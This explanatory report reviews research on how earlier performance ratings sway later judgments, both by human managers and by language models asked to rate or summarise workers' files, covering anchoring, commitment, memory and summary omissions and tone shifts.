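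In all four years, women rated themselves lower than men rated themselves, and women of colour rated themselves lowest. Managers rated every group lower than its members had rated themselves. They lowered women's scores slightly less than men's, which offset much of the gender difference. But they lowered the scores of people of colour more than those of white employees, so women of colour received the lowest final ratings. In the United States, the racial gap was widest for Black employees. To close it, between 22% and 28% of them would have needed a rating one point higher.

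When managers could not see the self-ratings in 2016, their ratings fell on average, and the correlation with the self-ratings dropped from .46 to .41. If low self-ratings had been reducing the ratings managers gave women of colour, these women should have benefited most from the change. Yet the race and gender gaps barely changed. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that managers relied instead on the previous year's ratings, which were still available and already reflected that year's self-ratings. The correlation between a manager's rating of an employee and the same manager's rating a year earlier was .43 in 2016, compared with .38 in normal years.

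That is a small rise, from about 14% of the variance to about 18%, and it has other possible explanations. The researchers had no record of whether managers looked up old ratings, although Bohnet told the Harvard Gazette, in *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), that managers must have gone back to the previous year's self-evaluations. Without a self-rating, managers had only their own opinion to go on. If that opinion was stable, successive ratings would correlate more closely even if no manager looked up an old one. The comparison years are also imperfect, because the rating before 2017's was the unusual one from 2016.

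Carry-over also isn't needed to explain why the gaps persisted. According to the working paper, managers were already offsetting the gender difference in normal years, so there was little left for the change to correct, and the racial gap came mostly from the managers' own ratings.

Newcomers offer a cleaner comparison because they had no earlier ratings at the firm. Among employees in their first year, hiding the self-ratings brought women of colour level with white men and women. Men of colour, who tended to rate themselves higher, lost that advantage and came out lowest. This fits the idea that old ratings had maintained the gap among longer-serving employees. But the groups were small, and a difference of that size would occur by chance about one time in seven even if hiding self-ratings had no special effect on these women. Managers also had no earlier opinions of newcomers, so the result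 can't separate the effect of recorded ratings from the effect of managers' existing opinions.

The firm has since stopped showing managers the self-ratings. The researchers could not tell whether this made its ratings more accurate, because they had no objective measure of performance.

### Standing by a decision

Experiments on commitment usually begin with a hiring or promotion choice. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Sola, 2016) describes the classic experiment, by Bazerman and colleagues (1982). Students played the vice president of a retail company and promoted one of three candidates to run a store. They then received figures suggesting the new manager was doing badly. A comparison group saw the same figures but learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Students who had chosen the manager themselves recommended larger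 pay rises, saw more potential in them and forecast higher sales and profits.

The comparison group was in much the same position as a manager who inherits a team, and it judged the failing store manager more harshly, as commitment predicts. The design couldn't show whether people also mark down someone they had opposed, so Schoorman (1988) studied supervisors rating their real employees in a large public organisation. Compared with employees they had played no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those whose hiring they had supported and lower ratings to those hired against their advice, though the second effect was weaker. The study had no independent measure of performance, so the supervisors may just have been good judges of whom to hire.

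Later experiments found that people overrate candidates they chose, but the results were mixed on whether they also underrate candidates they rejected. In *Bias in performance ratings* (2008), 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job and rated one person's performance in a second session. They overrated the person they had chosen but did not underrate the one they had rejected. Angelovski and colleagues added the missing independent standard. Their "employees" answered questions about a short business case, and both the managers and three outside experts graded the answers. Depending on the conditions, managers were too generous to the people they had picked or too harsh on those they had passed over. When managers had money at stake or had done the task themselves, they became less lenient with everyone, and the bias shifted from generosity towards the people they had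 picked to harshness towards the others.

In the same experiment, the employees also graded each other. Those who had taken no part in the hiring favoured the manager's choice and marked down the person the manager had rejected. In three versions of the experiment, they gave more weight to the manager's preference than to their own reading of the answers. So peer feedback in a work history file may not be an independent check on a manager's opinion if the peers knew what the manager thought.

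All these experiments start from a choice between candidates. Defending last year's rating is similar but milder, so the effect may be smaller. If the effect works the same way, manager A's commitment to earlier ratings would keep the ratings of A's favourites high more reliably than it would keep down the rating of someone A had rated 2.

### What raters notice and remember

*Selective Attention as a Determinant of Escalation Bias* (Kramer and Maas, 2020) tested whether these results arise because raters pay more attention to evidence that supports their earlier judgment. Participants recommended for or against an employee's promotion, then rated that employee from a report of good and bad results. As expected, they gave higher ratings to employees they had recommended. But eye-tracking showed that both groups spent the same proportion of their time on the favourable results, and that this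 proportion was unrelated to the rating. They apparently weighed the same facts differently. The report was only one page of figures, though, and a manager who sees only a fraction of what a worker does all year has far more room to look selectively.

Memory is a more likely cause. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 participants watched an average lecture followed by two good or two poor ones. When they later rated the average lecture from memory, those who had seen the good ones rated it higher. Their memory of one performance had shifted towards their general impression of the lecturer. Annual reviews rely heavily on memory, so a manager with a settled opinion of an employee will probably recall the year as more consistent than it was.

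The University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 204 samples, which found that people form one broad impression of a colleague, often in under a minute, and that this impression still relates to their opinion of the colleague more than a month later. The studies can't show that the impression causes the later opinion, and a month is short compared with a career.

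Under some conditions, earlier performance instead pushes the new rating in the opposite direction. In *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* (1985), 82 participants saw two good or two poor lectures and then an average one by the same lecturer. Those who had seen the poor lectures rated the average one higher, presumably because it looked good by comparison. When 71 others rated the last lecture from memory a day later, this contrast effect was weak and no longer statistically significant. Bravo and Kravitz (1996), in *Context effects in performance appraisals*, found a contrast effect among 207 students who rated three different instructors, and poor examples had more effect than good ones. However, Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, showed that the standard design in this literature allows more than one interpretation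 of the results.

Contrast seems most likely when raters have just watched a striking difference. Ratings seem more likely to be pulled towards past ones when raters read an old score, as in the British and Italian experiments, or rate from memory. Ordinary reviews involve both old scores and memory, but a worker who suddenly goes from bad to average might still be rated too highly for a short time.

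Initial ratings can influence later ones (Sumer and Knight, 1996, cited in Weyhrauch and Culbertson, 2015). The kind of decision a manager made earlier can also influence later ratings, even if the manager never rated the worker. In *Identifying the Strongest or the Weakest Link*, Weyhrauch and Culbertson showed 102 students the same videos of four women performing CPR. Some students had to name the best performer, some had to name the worst, and others rated how much each woman deserved to be selected. Two days later, all the students rated the four women from memory on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.60 among students who had picked the best performer, 4.03 among those who had rated all four women, and 3.35 among those who had picked the worst. This suggests that a manager who has just had to choose someone to lay off may rate the rest of the team more harshly.

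### When an old rating deserves weight

An earlier rating is evidence. Performance is partly stable, this year's information is incomplete, and a manager who ignored the past would often make worse predictions. How much weight is right depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the share of the old rating's variance that reflects the worker, *b* the same share for this year's evidence, and *s* the correlation between the worker's true performance in the two years. If both sources are on the same scale and their errors are unrelated, the best prediction of this year's true performance weights them in the ratio

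old rating : new evidence = *s*√*a*(1 − *b*) : √*b*(1 − *s*²*a*)

The old rating gets no weight if performance doesn't persist (*s* = 0) or if this year's evidence is perfect (*b* = 1). The table shows the old rating's share of the total weight. It uses illustrative values of *s* and *b* and sets *a* at .52, the older estimate of how closely two supervisors agree.

| This year's evidence (*b*) | Changeable performance (*s* = .3) | Fairly stable (*s* = .7) | Fixed (*s* = 1) |
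|---|---|---|---|
| Thin (.2) | 29% | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate (.5) | 14% | 32% | 52% |
| Good (.8) | 5% | 13% | 25% |

The British participants behaved roughly as if they gave the old rating 46% of the weight. That is defensible if performance is fairly stable, since they had only three vague facts about the year. A manager who has watched someone work for twelve months and has the measured results should give the old rating much less weight. If the weight stays the same regardless of how much new evidence there is, it is excessive.

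The last column can also describe managers who believe that people don't change, since they act as if *s* were 1. With moderate evidence, they would put 52% of the weight on the old rating, when 14% would be right for a worker whose performance varies. Heslin, Latham and VandeWalle (2005) found in four studies that people who believe others can change more readily acknowledged both improvement and decline after a first observation. People who began with the fixed view gave more credit for improvement than a comparison group after a self-persuasion exercise, and their new view lasted at least six weeks.

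The formula assumes that the errors in the old rating and the new impression are unrelated, which isn't true when both come from the same manager. The manager's quirks then affect both, so the old rating adds less than the table suggests. The problem is worse if the manager reads the old rating before forming the new impression, because the new impression then already includes some of the old rating, and averaging the two counts it twice. The old rating should also lose its weight if someone learns that it was wrong. For example, if manager A's first rating of 2 was based on a project that failed because of a supplier, it shouldn't count in year 2, even for a worker whose performance is very stable.

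Employers with good performance data can test whether an old judgment carries too much weight by checking whether it still predicts performance, and not only decisions. Black and Vance, in *Do First Impressions Last?*, did this with minor league baseball, which has performance data that few offices can match. Early in a player's career, the initial assessment of his ability predicted his later performance, but once he had some experience, it no longer did. Yet among players with equal performance, the initial assessment was still associated with promotion at least six years after it was made. Teams may have valued something that the statistics miss, but by the available measures the old assessment was no longer useful.

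Giving too much weight to past ratings also affects how hard people work. In Müller and Weinschenk's model, an employee works for two periods, and the supervisor sometimes misreads second-period performance that conflicts with the first rating as matching it. Suppose this happens 30% of the time, and that effort raises the chance of a good second period from 40% to 80%. Whether the first rating was good or bad, effort then raises the chance of a good second rating by only 28 percentage points, compared with 40 under an unbiased supervisor. The employee therefore has less reason to work hard in the second period. The incentive is stronger in the first period, because the first rating now influences the second as well. Unless the bias is very strong, an employer that designs pay optimally can use the extra early effort to make up for the later loss, leaving its profits unchanged.

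## How earlier ratings sway a model

An old rating can sway a language model that has had no contact with the worker and made no earlier decision about them, because the rating is part of the text from which the model computes its reply. Researchers have measured this effect in many experiments since 2024, but in almost all of them the models judged essays, code, messages or factual questions, not work histories.

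### Why a score in the input matters

Everything in a model's input affects the probability of each fragment of its reply, and the model has no separate step for setting aside other people's opinions. In the texts that models learn from, two assessments of the same thing usually agree, so a low score in the input probably makes another low score more likely, even when the first has nothing to do with the quality of the work.

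In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in GPT-4.1, because OpenAI's interface reports the probabilities. They asked the model to grade a piece of creative writing from 0 to 5. With no history in the input, the probability that the score would begin with a 5 was 93%. They then gave it the same text with a note saying that it was a revision and that an earlier version had received a low score. The probability of a 5 fell to almost zero, and a score beginning with 4 became almost certain. The researchers picked this example because the effect was strong, so it shows how an earlier rating can shift a score but not how large the shift usually is.

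An earlier number, or anchor, sways a model more when the model has little else to go on. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an anchoring index for the open model gpt-oss-120B. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect on the answer and 1 if the answer moves as far as the anchor does. On general-knowledge questions, where the model knew the answer, the median was 0. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. That may be reasonable, since those questions give no other information. People typically score about 0.49. Earlier research summarised in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) suggests that confidence matters more than accuracy. Models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and remain susceptible when they are right but have low confidence.

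A model can use five years of figures to judge the invented worker's results, but it has only manager A's comment on teamwork, so it will probably repeat that opinion.

Scores that the model has just written can have the same effect. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored two qualities of the same texts in one reply. Its scores for the two qualities correlated at .979, while human scores correlated at .315. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports an essay-scoring test in which asking for each quality in a separate call roughly halved this kind of overlap. A manager who wants separate scores for planning and communication should therefore request each in its own call.

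### The same text with a low score attached

The main experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, who work at the messaging company Infobip, used 20 short texts: summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. All were competent but not outstanding. Eight models graded each text from 0 to 5 against written criteria, with 4 as the pass mark, under three conditions:

1. The model saw the task, the text and the criteria.
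2. It also saw a note that the text was a revision.
3. It saw the note, an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99.

The researchers repeated each combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 calls, and got 185,271 usable scores. The prior score was random, so it contained no information about the text. The table compares the third condition with the first.

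| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models lowered their scores by more than the choice of texts could easily explain. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, and the drops for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma were very small. Size did not predict how much a model's scores changed, since the scores of the smallest and largest Llama models moved in the same direction but by very different amounts, and those of the middle one hardly moved. The figure for Claude is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.25 to −1.14, because the effect differed greatly between texts.

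A drop of 0.41 is less than a tenth of the scale, but it lowered GPT-4.1's pass rate by 14 points because many of the texts were close to the pass mark. Performance ratings have similar cut-offs wherever a category determines an employee's bonus.

It is less clear which part of the added text caused the drop. On the creative-writing example, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with the prior score and attempt number. The attempt number could have contributed, since a fourth attempt suggests three failures, but no condition included the attempt number without a prior score. On that text, the value of the prior score made almost no difference, and a 1.0 lowered the grade about as much as a 3.9. On one of the summaries, though, GPT-4.1's grade rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the prior score.

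It was partly reasonable for the models to respond to the score, because they were not told it was random and a real earlier grade would have been informative. But the score belonged to an earlier version, and the models could read the whole current version, so they had little reason to rely on someone else's opinion. A model judging a worker has a better reason to use old ratings, because a file never contains the whole of a worker's year, and it may well use them more.

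All the prior scores were also below the pass mark. The experiment therefore applies to the invented worker's 2s but not to the more common case of a lenient manager who has filled a file with 4s. Other experiments used high numbers as well as low ones. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an early study of GPT models, 151 of 162 differences between answers went in the direction of the hints. Generous old ratings probably raise new ones too, but nobody has measured by how much.

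### A second look at wrong labels

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested whether seeing an earlier error makes it harder for a model to correct. They used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each case into one of three categories, and an older model had misclassified about half of the cases.

GPT-4.1 re-evaluated the 222 errors. Without the old label it corrected 48 of them (21.6%), and with an added note that this was a re-evaluation it corrected 51. When the input also included the old, wrong label, it corrected only 25 (11.3%), and the share of cases in which it repeated the same error rose from 66% to 82%. The cases were evidently hard, since GPT-4.1 made the same mistake in most of them even without seeing the label.

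The researchers made up a wrong label for each of the 219 cases that the older model had got right. Showing GPT-4.1 these labels lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label in 17 of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without a label.

Every label in these tests was wrong, so the tests can't show whether old labels do more harm than good when some are right. They do show that when an employer asks a model to reassess a worker who disputes an unfair rating, the model is less likely to find the error if the input includes that rating.

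### A random number or somebody's opinion

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones are better at ignoring plainly irrelevant numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions after showing them a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low. When the prompt described the number as the output of a random generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their answers, while the small open model Qwen3-8B followed the number almost completely. The newer models resisted it partly because they already knew many of the answers. In the preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for it.

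A separate test by Jhang is more relevant to old ratings. The models estimated how likely it was that one of two everyday options would be better for a particular person. Every model's estimates shifted substantially when an adviser who had looked into the person's circumstances recommended an option, while labels that the prompt described as random generally had small effects. A sensible reader would respond the same way. But an old rating is presented to the model as the view of a manager who knew the worker, so it resembles the adviser's recommendation much more than a random number. Better resistance to random numbers therefore does little to stop a bad rating from swaying a model.

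A verdict suggested in words can also sway a model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), models checked code for security flaws using prompts that contained a cue towards one verdict. Six models moved towards the cue, GPT moved away from it, and Mistral moved either way depending on the wording. The cues had more effect on verdicts about flaws that take reasoning to find than on verdicts about those that match a familiar pattern. Assessing a colleague's judgment or leadership is more like finding the flaws that take reasoning.

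A model that resists the influence of earlier ratings isn't necessarily accurate either. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 closely followed an error count supplied in the prompt. Two Gemini models mostly ignored it but still counted too few errors.

The stated source of a text also affects how models rate it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on political and health topics, and changed only the supposed author. Without an author, average agreement was above 90%. When the author was "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models. It fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 percentage points overall and 24 on international politics. DeepSeek's rating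 of one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should not hold that view.

Nobody has run this test with comments attributed to "your line manager" and "a junior colleague", but a similar effect is plausible. A reader needs to know which ratings came from the same manager to decide how much weight to give them, but names and job titles could also sway the model. Employers could instead use neutral labels such as "manager A", which would show which ratings came from the same person and leave out most of the other information.

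If a model searches the file instead of receiving every document, which documents it opens and in what order can also matter. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of ten models on questions where some documents supported the right answer and others a wrong one. When the models searched for themselves, the order of the first page of results affected the answers of nine models, by between 8 and 66 percentage points. When they received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differed in more than the search. But the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that order mattered because the model sometimes didn't open the document supporting the right answer. When a document supporting the wrong answer was listed first, it adopted that answer in 43% of the trials in which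 it never opened the document supporting the right one, and in none of the 58 trials in which it did. A model that finds manager A's comment first and stops searching there could be swayed in the same way.

### Reasoning, warnings and removal

In one test, asking the model to think before it scored increased the effect of a low prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade one summary. The low prior score and its accompanying notes reduced the grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, and by 0.63 points when the prompt demanded a step-by-step analysis of each criterion.

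Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested reasoning more broadly, with seven models and short descriptions of management decisions. An irrelevant number moved every model's answers towards it, on average by 16% of the length of the scale, and more reasoning did not reduce this. Unlike people, the models showed no tendency to escalate their commitment to an earlier decision, and if anything leaned the other way, which fits the idea that a model has nothing to defend. The test was limited, because only five of the descriptions concerned anchoring and the reasoning was short, with GPT-5.1 using fewer than 120 tokens (word fragments) on average. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found milder anchoring in reasoning models than in others. But those models differ in much besides reasoning, whereas Kraishan could switch reasoning on and off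 in the same model for two of the four families. An employer shouldn't count on a reasoning model to discount an old rating.

Warning a model to ignore earlier ratings only partly works. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision notes. On the summary, the grade still fell by 0.46 points. The warning stopped the model from giving higher grades after higher prior scores, but any prior score still lowered the grade. With the same warning, accuracy on the messaging cases that the older model had got right was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. On the cases the older model had got wrong, the warning helped only in part. GPT-4.1 corrected 11.3% of them with the old label and no warning, 22.5% with the label and the warning, and 29.7% without the label. The warning is therefore worth including when the label has to stay.

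Kraishan tried a different instruction, telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring on all five descriptions, but by less than a tenth, and the result could be due to chance. Repeating the request and averaging the answers is no solution either, because it makes a score more stable but not more accurate, according to *LLM Judges as Raters*.

Telling a model to ignore something can also distort its answers in new ways. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a promotion. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and others left them out. Telling the models to ignore race and gender reduced the average differences between groups, though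 not completely. But it also moved individual answers further from those the models gave when the information was missing. For GPT-4.1, this distance grew by about a fifth when the model was told to ignore the information, and more than doubled when it was told to imagine not knowing it.

They then placed a redacted version of the case in the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. GPT-4.1's answers were still almost twice as far from the blind ones as they had been with no instruction. The same may well apply to ratings. If a manager asks a chatbot to remove the old ratings from a file and then asks for an assessment in the same conversation, the ratings are still in the input. To keep them out, the manager has to put the redacted file into a new conversation.

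Leaving out the old score is the only method that reliably prevents exposure, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend it where the work allows. For a personnel file, this means removing verdicts in words as well as numbers, since "not a team player" could carry manager A's opinion into the reply without any rating. But the model then can't use whatever real evidence the old rating contains.

An employer can keep most of that evidence by splitting the assessment into two steps. The model first assesses this year's work without the old ratings. A person then decides how much weight those ratings deserve and records the decision. That weight may still be wrong, but the worker can challenge it because it is on record. If the old ratings are in the prompt, nobody can tell from the model's reply how much they counted.

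### Several workers in one conversation

Some models also fail to revise their own earlier answers in a conversation when they should. In one type of reasoning task in *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of the conversations in which new facts had changed the correct answer, compared with 2% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. If a manager adds a forgotten achievement after the model has proposed a rating, the rating may therefore stay the same, even when a fresh request that included the achievement would have produced a different one.

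Earlier verdicts on other people's work can also sway a model. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested this with yes-or-no questions about whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether an online comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Twelve models answered each of 63 test questions alone, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 other questions from the same area, with answers that were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The experiment took 84,088 calls to the models.

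The average shift in the probability of a given answer was small, at about five percentage points (*d* = −0.17, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts). But the model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of the comparisons. A few of these would have changed anyway, since models gave the same answer only about 97% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly without any history. About 7% of the replies contained no clear yes or no, and under extreme assumptions about them, *d* could be anywhere between −0.03 and −0.32.

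The effect was more than twice as large on questions where the model's answers had varied without any history (*d* = −0.36) as on those where it always gave the same answer (−0.15). A history of mostly "no" answers moved verdicts about 1.5 times as far as a history of mostly "yes" answers. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference in a follow-up with two models. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 still shifted by the average amount.

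The direction of the shift is uncertain. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no", but in the paper's own formula and worked examples, a run of "no" answers made the next answer more likely to be "yes". A worker whose file comes after several poor ones might therefore lose or gain, and in either case the verdict would depend partly on whose files came first.

The effect was largest for code review, where 29% of the most common answers changed, compared with 6% for meals. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, though, earlier scores affected code review least. The type of question may explain the difference. The models in that experiment graded against written criteria, while Temkit asked whether code was "production-ready", a looser standard. Many questions in a performance review, such as whether someone is ready for promotion, are at least as loose.

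A manager with eight direct reports would do better to assess each one in a new conversation. In a single chat, the last worker's assessment would follow seven verdicts on other people, which is more than enough for the full effect. Alternating strong and weak performers is a poor substitute, because an even mix of good and bad ratings also shifted later verdicts. Unrelated factual questions had much less effect in a follow-up test, so the earlier judgments seem to matter more than the length of the conversation. Temkit notes that companies batch items together to save money, but the saving is trivial for a team of eight. The manager can still compare the assessments afterwards.

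### The test nobody has run

No published experiment seems to have changed the old ratings in real or simulated personnel files and measured the effect on a model's judgments. *From Text to Insight* (2026) is closer to the workplace than most studies. In it, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models rated 744 pieces of written work, but they judged single pieces rather than work histories. The experiments with earlier scores and verdicts also had no human comparison group, so they don't show whether a model is swayed more or less than a manager who reads the same material.

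An employer could use a simple counterfactual test, which changes one item in the input and measures the change in the output, to find out how much earlier ratings sway a model. For the invented worker, it would prepare three versions of the file with identical results for all five years. One would keep manager A's ratings of 2, 2 and 3, another would leave them out, and the third would replace them with 4s. The model would propose a rating for year 5 many times from each version, each time in a new conversation. If the proposals averaged 3.4 with the low ratings and 4.0 with the high ones, manager A's ratings would make a difference of 0.6 points, even though someone else managed the worker for the last two years.

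Whether 0.6 is too much depends on how well the old ratings predict current work, which the employer can estimate from its own records. Giving the same three versions to managers who don't know the worker would show whether the model amplifies the old judgment or just passes it on.

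## What a model's summary keeps, drops and rewords

An employer can measure how much old ratings influence a proposed rating, because the result is a number. But many managers ask the model for a summary instead. The summary can make an old judgment sound weaker or stronger without changing any number the employer could check.

Any summary leaves out most of the file. To write one, a model selects which entries to mention, compresses several of them into one claim, and chooses the words. It doesn't do these in separate steps, but anyone who has the file can tell them apart by comparing it with the summary.

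### From "not a team player" to "has struggled with collaboration"

Three small changes could turn manager A's single comment in the invented worker's file into a general weakness:

| Operation | What the summary loses | How the sentence might then read |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The disputed project and the lack of an example | "In year 1, manager A described the worker as not a team player." |
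| Compressing | The year, and the fact that only one manager wrote it | "Managers have described the worker as not a team player." |
| Choosing words | Any sign that this is an opinion | "The worker has struggled with collaboration." |

The last version presents manager A's opinion as a fact about the worker. "Has struggled" suggests a difficulty that lasted or came back, and "collaboration" covers far more than one project. But someone who checked the sentence against the file would find manager A's comment and might well accept it as enough support.

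The ratings are just as open to interpretation. A summary could describe 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 as "mixed ratings", "an average performer" or "steady improvement", and the file would support each phrase. Words like "struggled", "mixed" and "steady" are evaluative framing, which is wording that adds a judgment to the facts. Framing can also soften a judgment. "Prefers to work independently" sounds almost like praise, so if manager A was right about the worker, the next manager would miss a warning.

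A summary can avoid all these problems in fewer than fifty words, as this example does: "Measured results rose every year. Ratings rose from 2 to 4, and the manager changed after year 3. In year 1, after a disputed project, manager A wrote 'not a team player' without an example. The file contains no other comment on teamwork."

### What goes missing

When language models summarize, they seem to leave things out more often than they make things up. *Gavel* (2026) tested models on 100 long legal cases and found that they were more likely to omit key information than to invent it. On the longest cases, every model's summary was much shorter than the human one.

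Omissions are also harder to catch because, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect. The source may support every sentence in the summary even when the summary leaves out a condition or qualification that the meaning depends on. Their method changes one fact in the source, keeps the summary as it is, and measures how much the probability a model assigns to the summary falls. It should fall more if the summary depends on the fact than if the summary ignores it. For the invented worker, someone could change "year 1" to "year 4" beside manager A's comment. "Has struggled with collaboration" would fit both versions about equally well, which would show that the summary had dropped the date. The method gave a useful signal on 80 matched pairs of summaries, but the signal also depends on how the summary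 words the fact. A manager can get much of the benefit by listing five or six important facts before reading the summary and then looking for each one.

When a file contains both praise and criticism, the summary may give too much space to one of them. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, measured this with sets of conflicting product reviews and tweets. They estimated how well each summary covered the documents on each side, then calculated the imbalance within single summaries and across all the summaries pooled together. In the pooled measure, a summary that favoured the critics could cancel out one that favoured the admirers. Retraining three small open models cut the pooled imbalance by 62–73%, but the imbalance within single summaries by only 12–21%. A model can therefore look nearly balanced across a whole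 company and still give one worker a summary dominated by criticism. Prompting the models for balance also reduced the imbalance, but it made the summaries worse, and much worse for one model.

Covering every document equally is not quite the right goal when summarizing a work history file. Manager A wrote three of the invented worker's five reviews, so a summary that covered all five equally would give most of its space to one person's opinion.

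### A life in a paragraph

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) is probably the study closest to summarising a career. Three small open models summarised interviews, each about 3,500 words long, in which 154 Americans described the chapters of their lives. Psychology students who knew the material then read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries.

The students repeatedly noticed that the models left out or glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death. Shortening the interviews also distorted some of them. One man described early success at school and then an addiction connected with his family, and a summary reported that his entire life had revolved around addiction. Another interviewee, who was Black, described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into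 "hatred for white people". In both cases the model replaced an account of circumstances with a statement about the person, much as the phrase "has struggled with collaboration" does.

The summaries also differed by group. They increased apparent competence most for white men and apparent warmth most for Black men. When the prompt stated that the interviewee was a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. Many of these shifts were small, and the researchers could not test the large commercial models because the interviews were confidential. But growth is one of the main things a career summary should report, so even a small tendency to miss it in one group would matter.

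Compression also varies with the model. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels with summaries by nine models. On average, each sentence in the Wikipedia summaries drew on about two chapters, while each sentence in GPT 5.4's drew on 2.7. A sentence that covers more of a novel, or more years of a career, has less room for details of who did what and when.

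### Changes of tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified the tone of each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. For product reviews, three of the four models changed the tone in 14.5–16% of cases, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. For interviews, the range was 22–26%. Complete reversals were rare. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral. In the interviews, most changes were from negative to neutral or neutral to negative.

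These models are older and mostly small, and some of the apparent changes may be mistakes by the model that classified the tone. The loss of warmth could still matter in performance reviews. Lenient managers write warmly about nearly everyone, so a neutral summary of one of their reviews may read as criticism, especially if a colleague's summary kept the warmth.

### The same record with a different gender

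*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether a person's gender affects how language models summarise real case records. No available study comes closer to a test on personnel files. London social workers wrote the records, which described 617 older people and their needs. Each record had a male and a female version, identical apart from gendered words such as "Mr" and "she". Two models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two older models, BART and T5, summarised both versions.

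Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women, but Gemma's did. Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. Its summaries were also blunter about men, describing them as "unable" to do something 373 times, compared with 276 times for women. They more often described men as having a "complex" history or need, and women as managing "despite" their problems. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of the same record with a woman's name mentioned only "health complications".

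Rickman also checked whether the models had invented the extra illnesses in some summaries. The four models named a condition that was not in the record 18 times in nearly 1.6 million opportunities. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from what it left out about women. BART and T5 sometimes selected different facts for women and men. In one pair, only the woman's summary from BART mentioned that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs".

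In social care, understating a woman's needs could mean she gets fewer services. In a performance review, understatement could instead help her, because blunt wording about a weakness would hurt the worker it describes. We therefore can't predict from the study which gender would be worse off if a model summarised work histories, but the study shows that the choice of model matters. The records were only 200–500 words long, so the models had much less to leave out than they would in a file covering several years.

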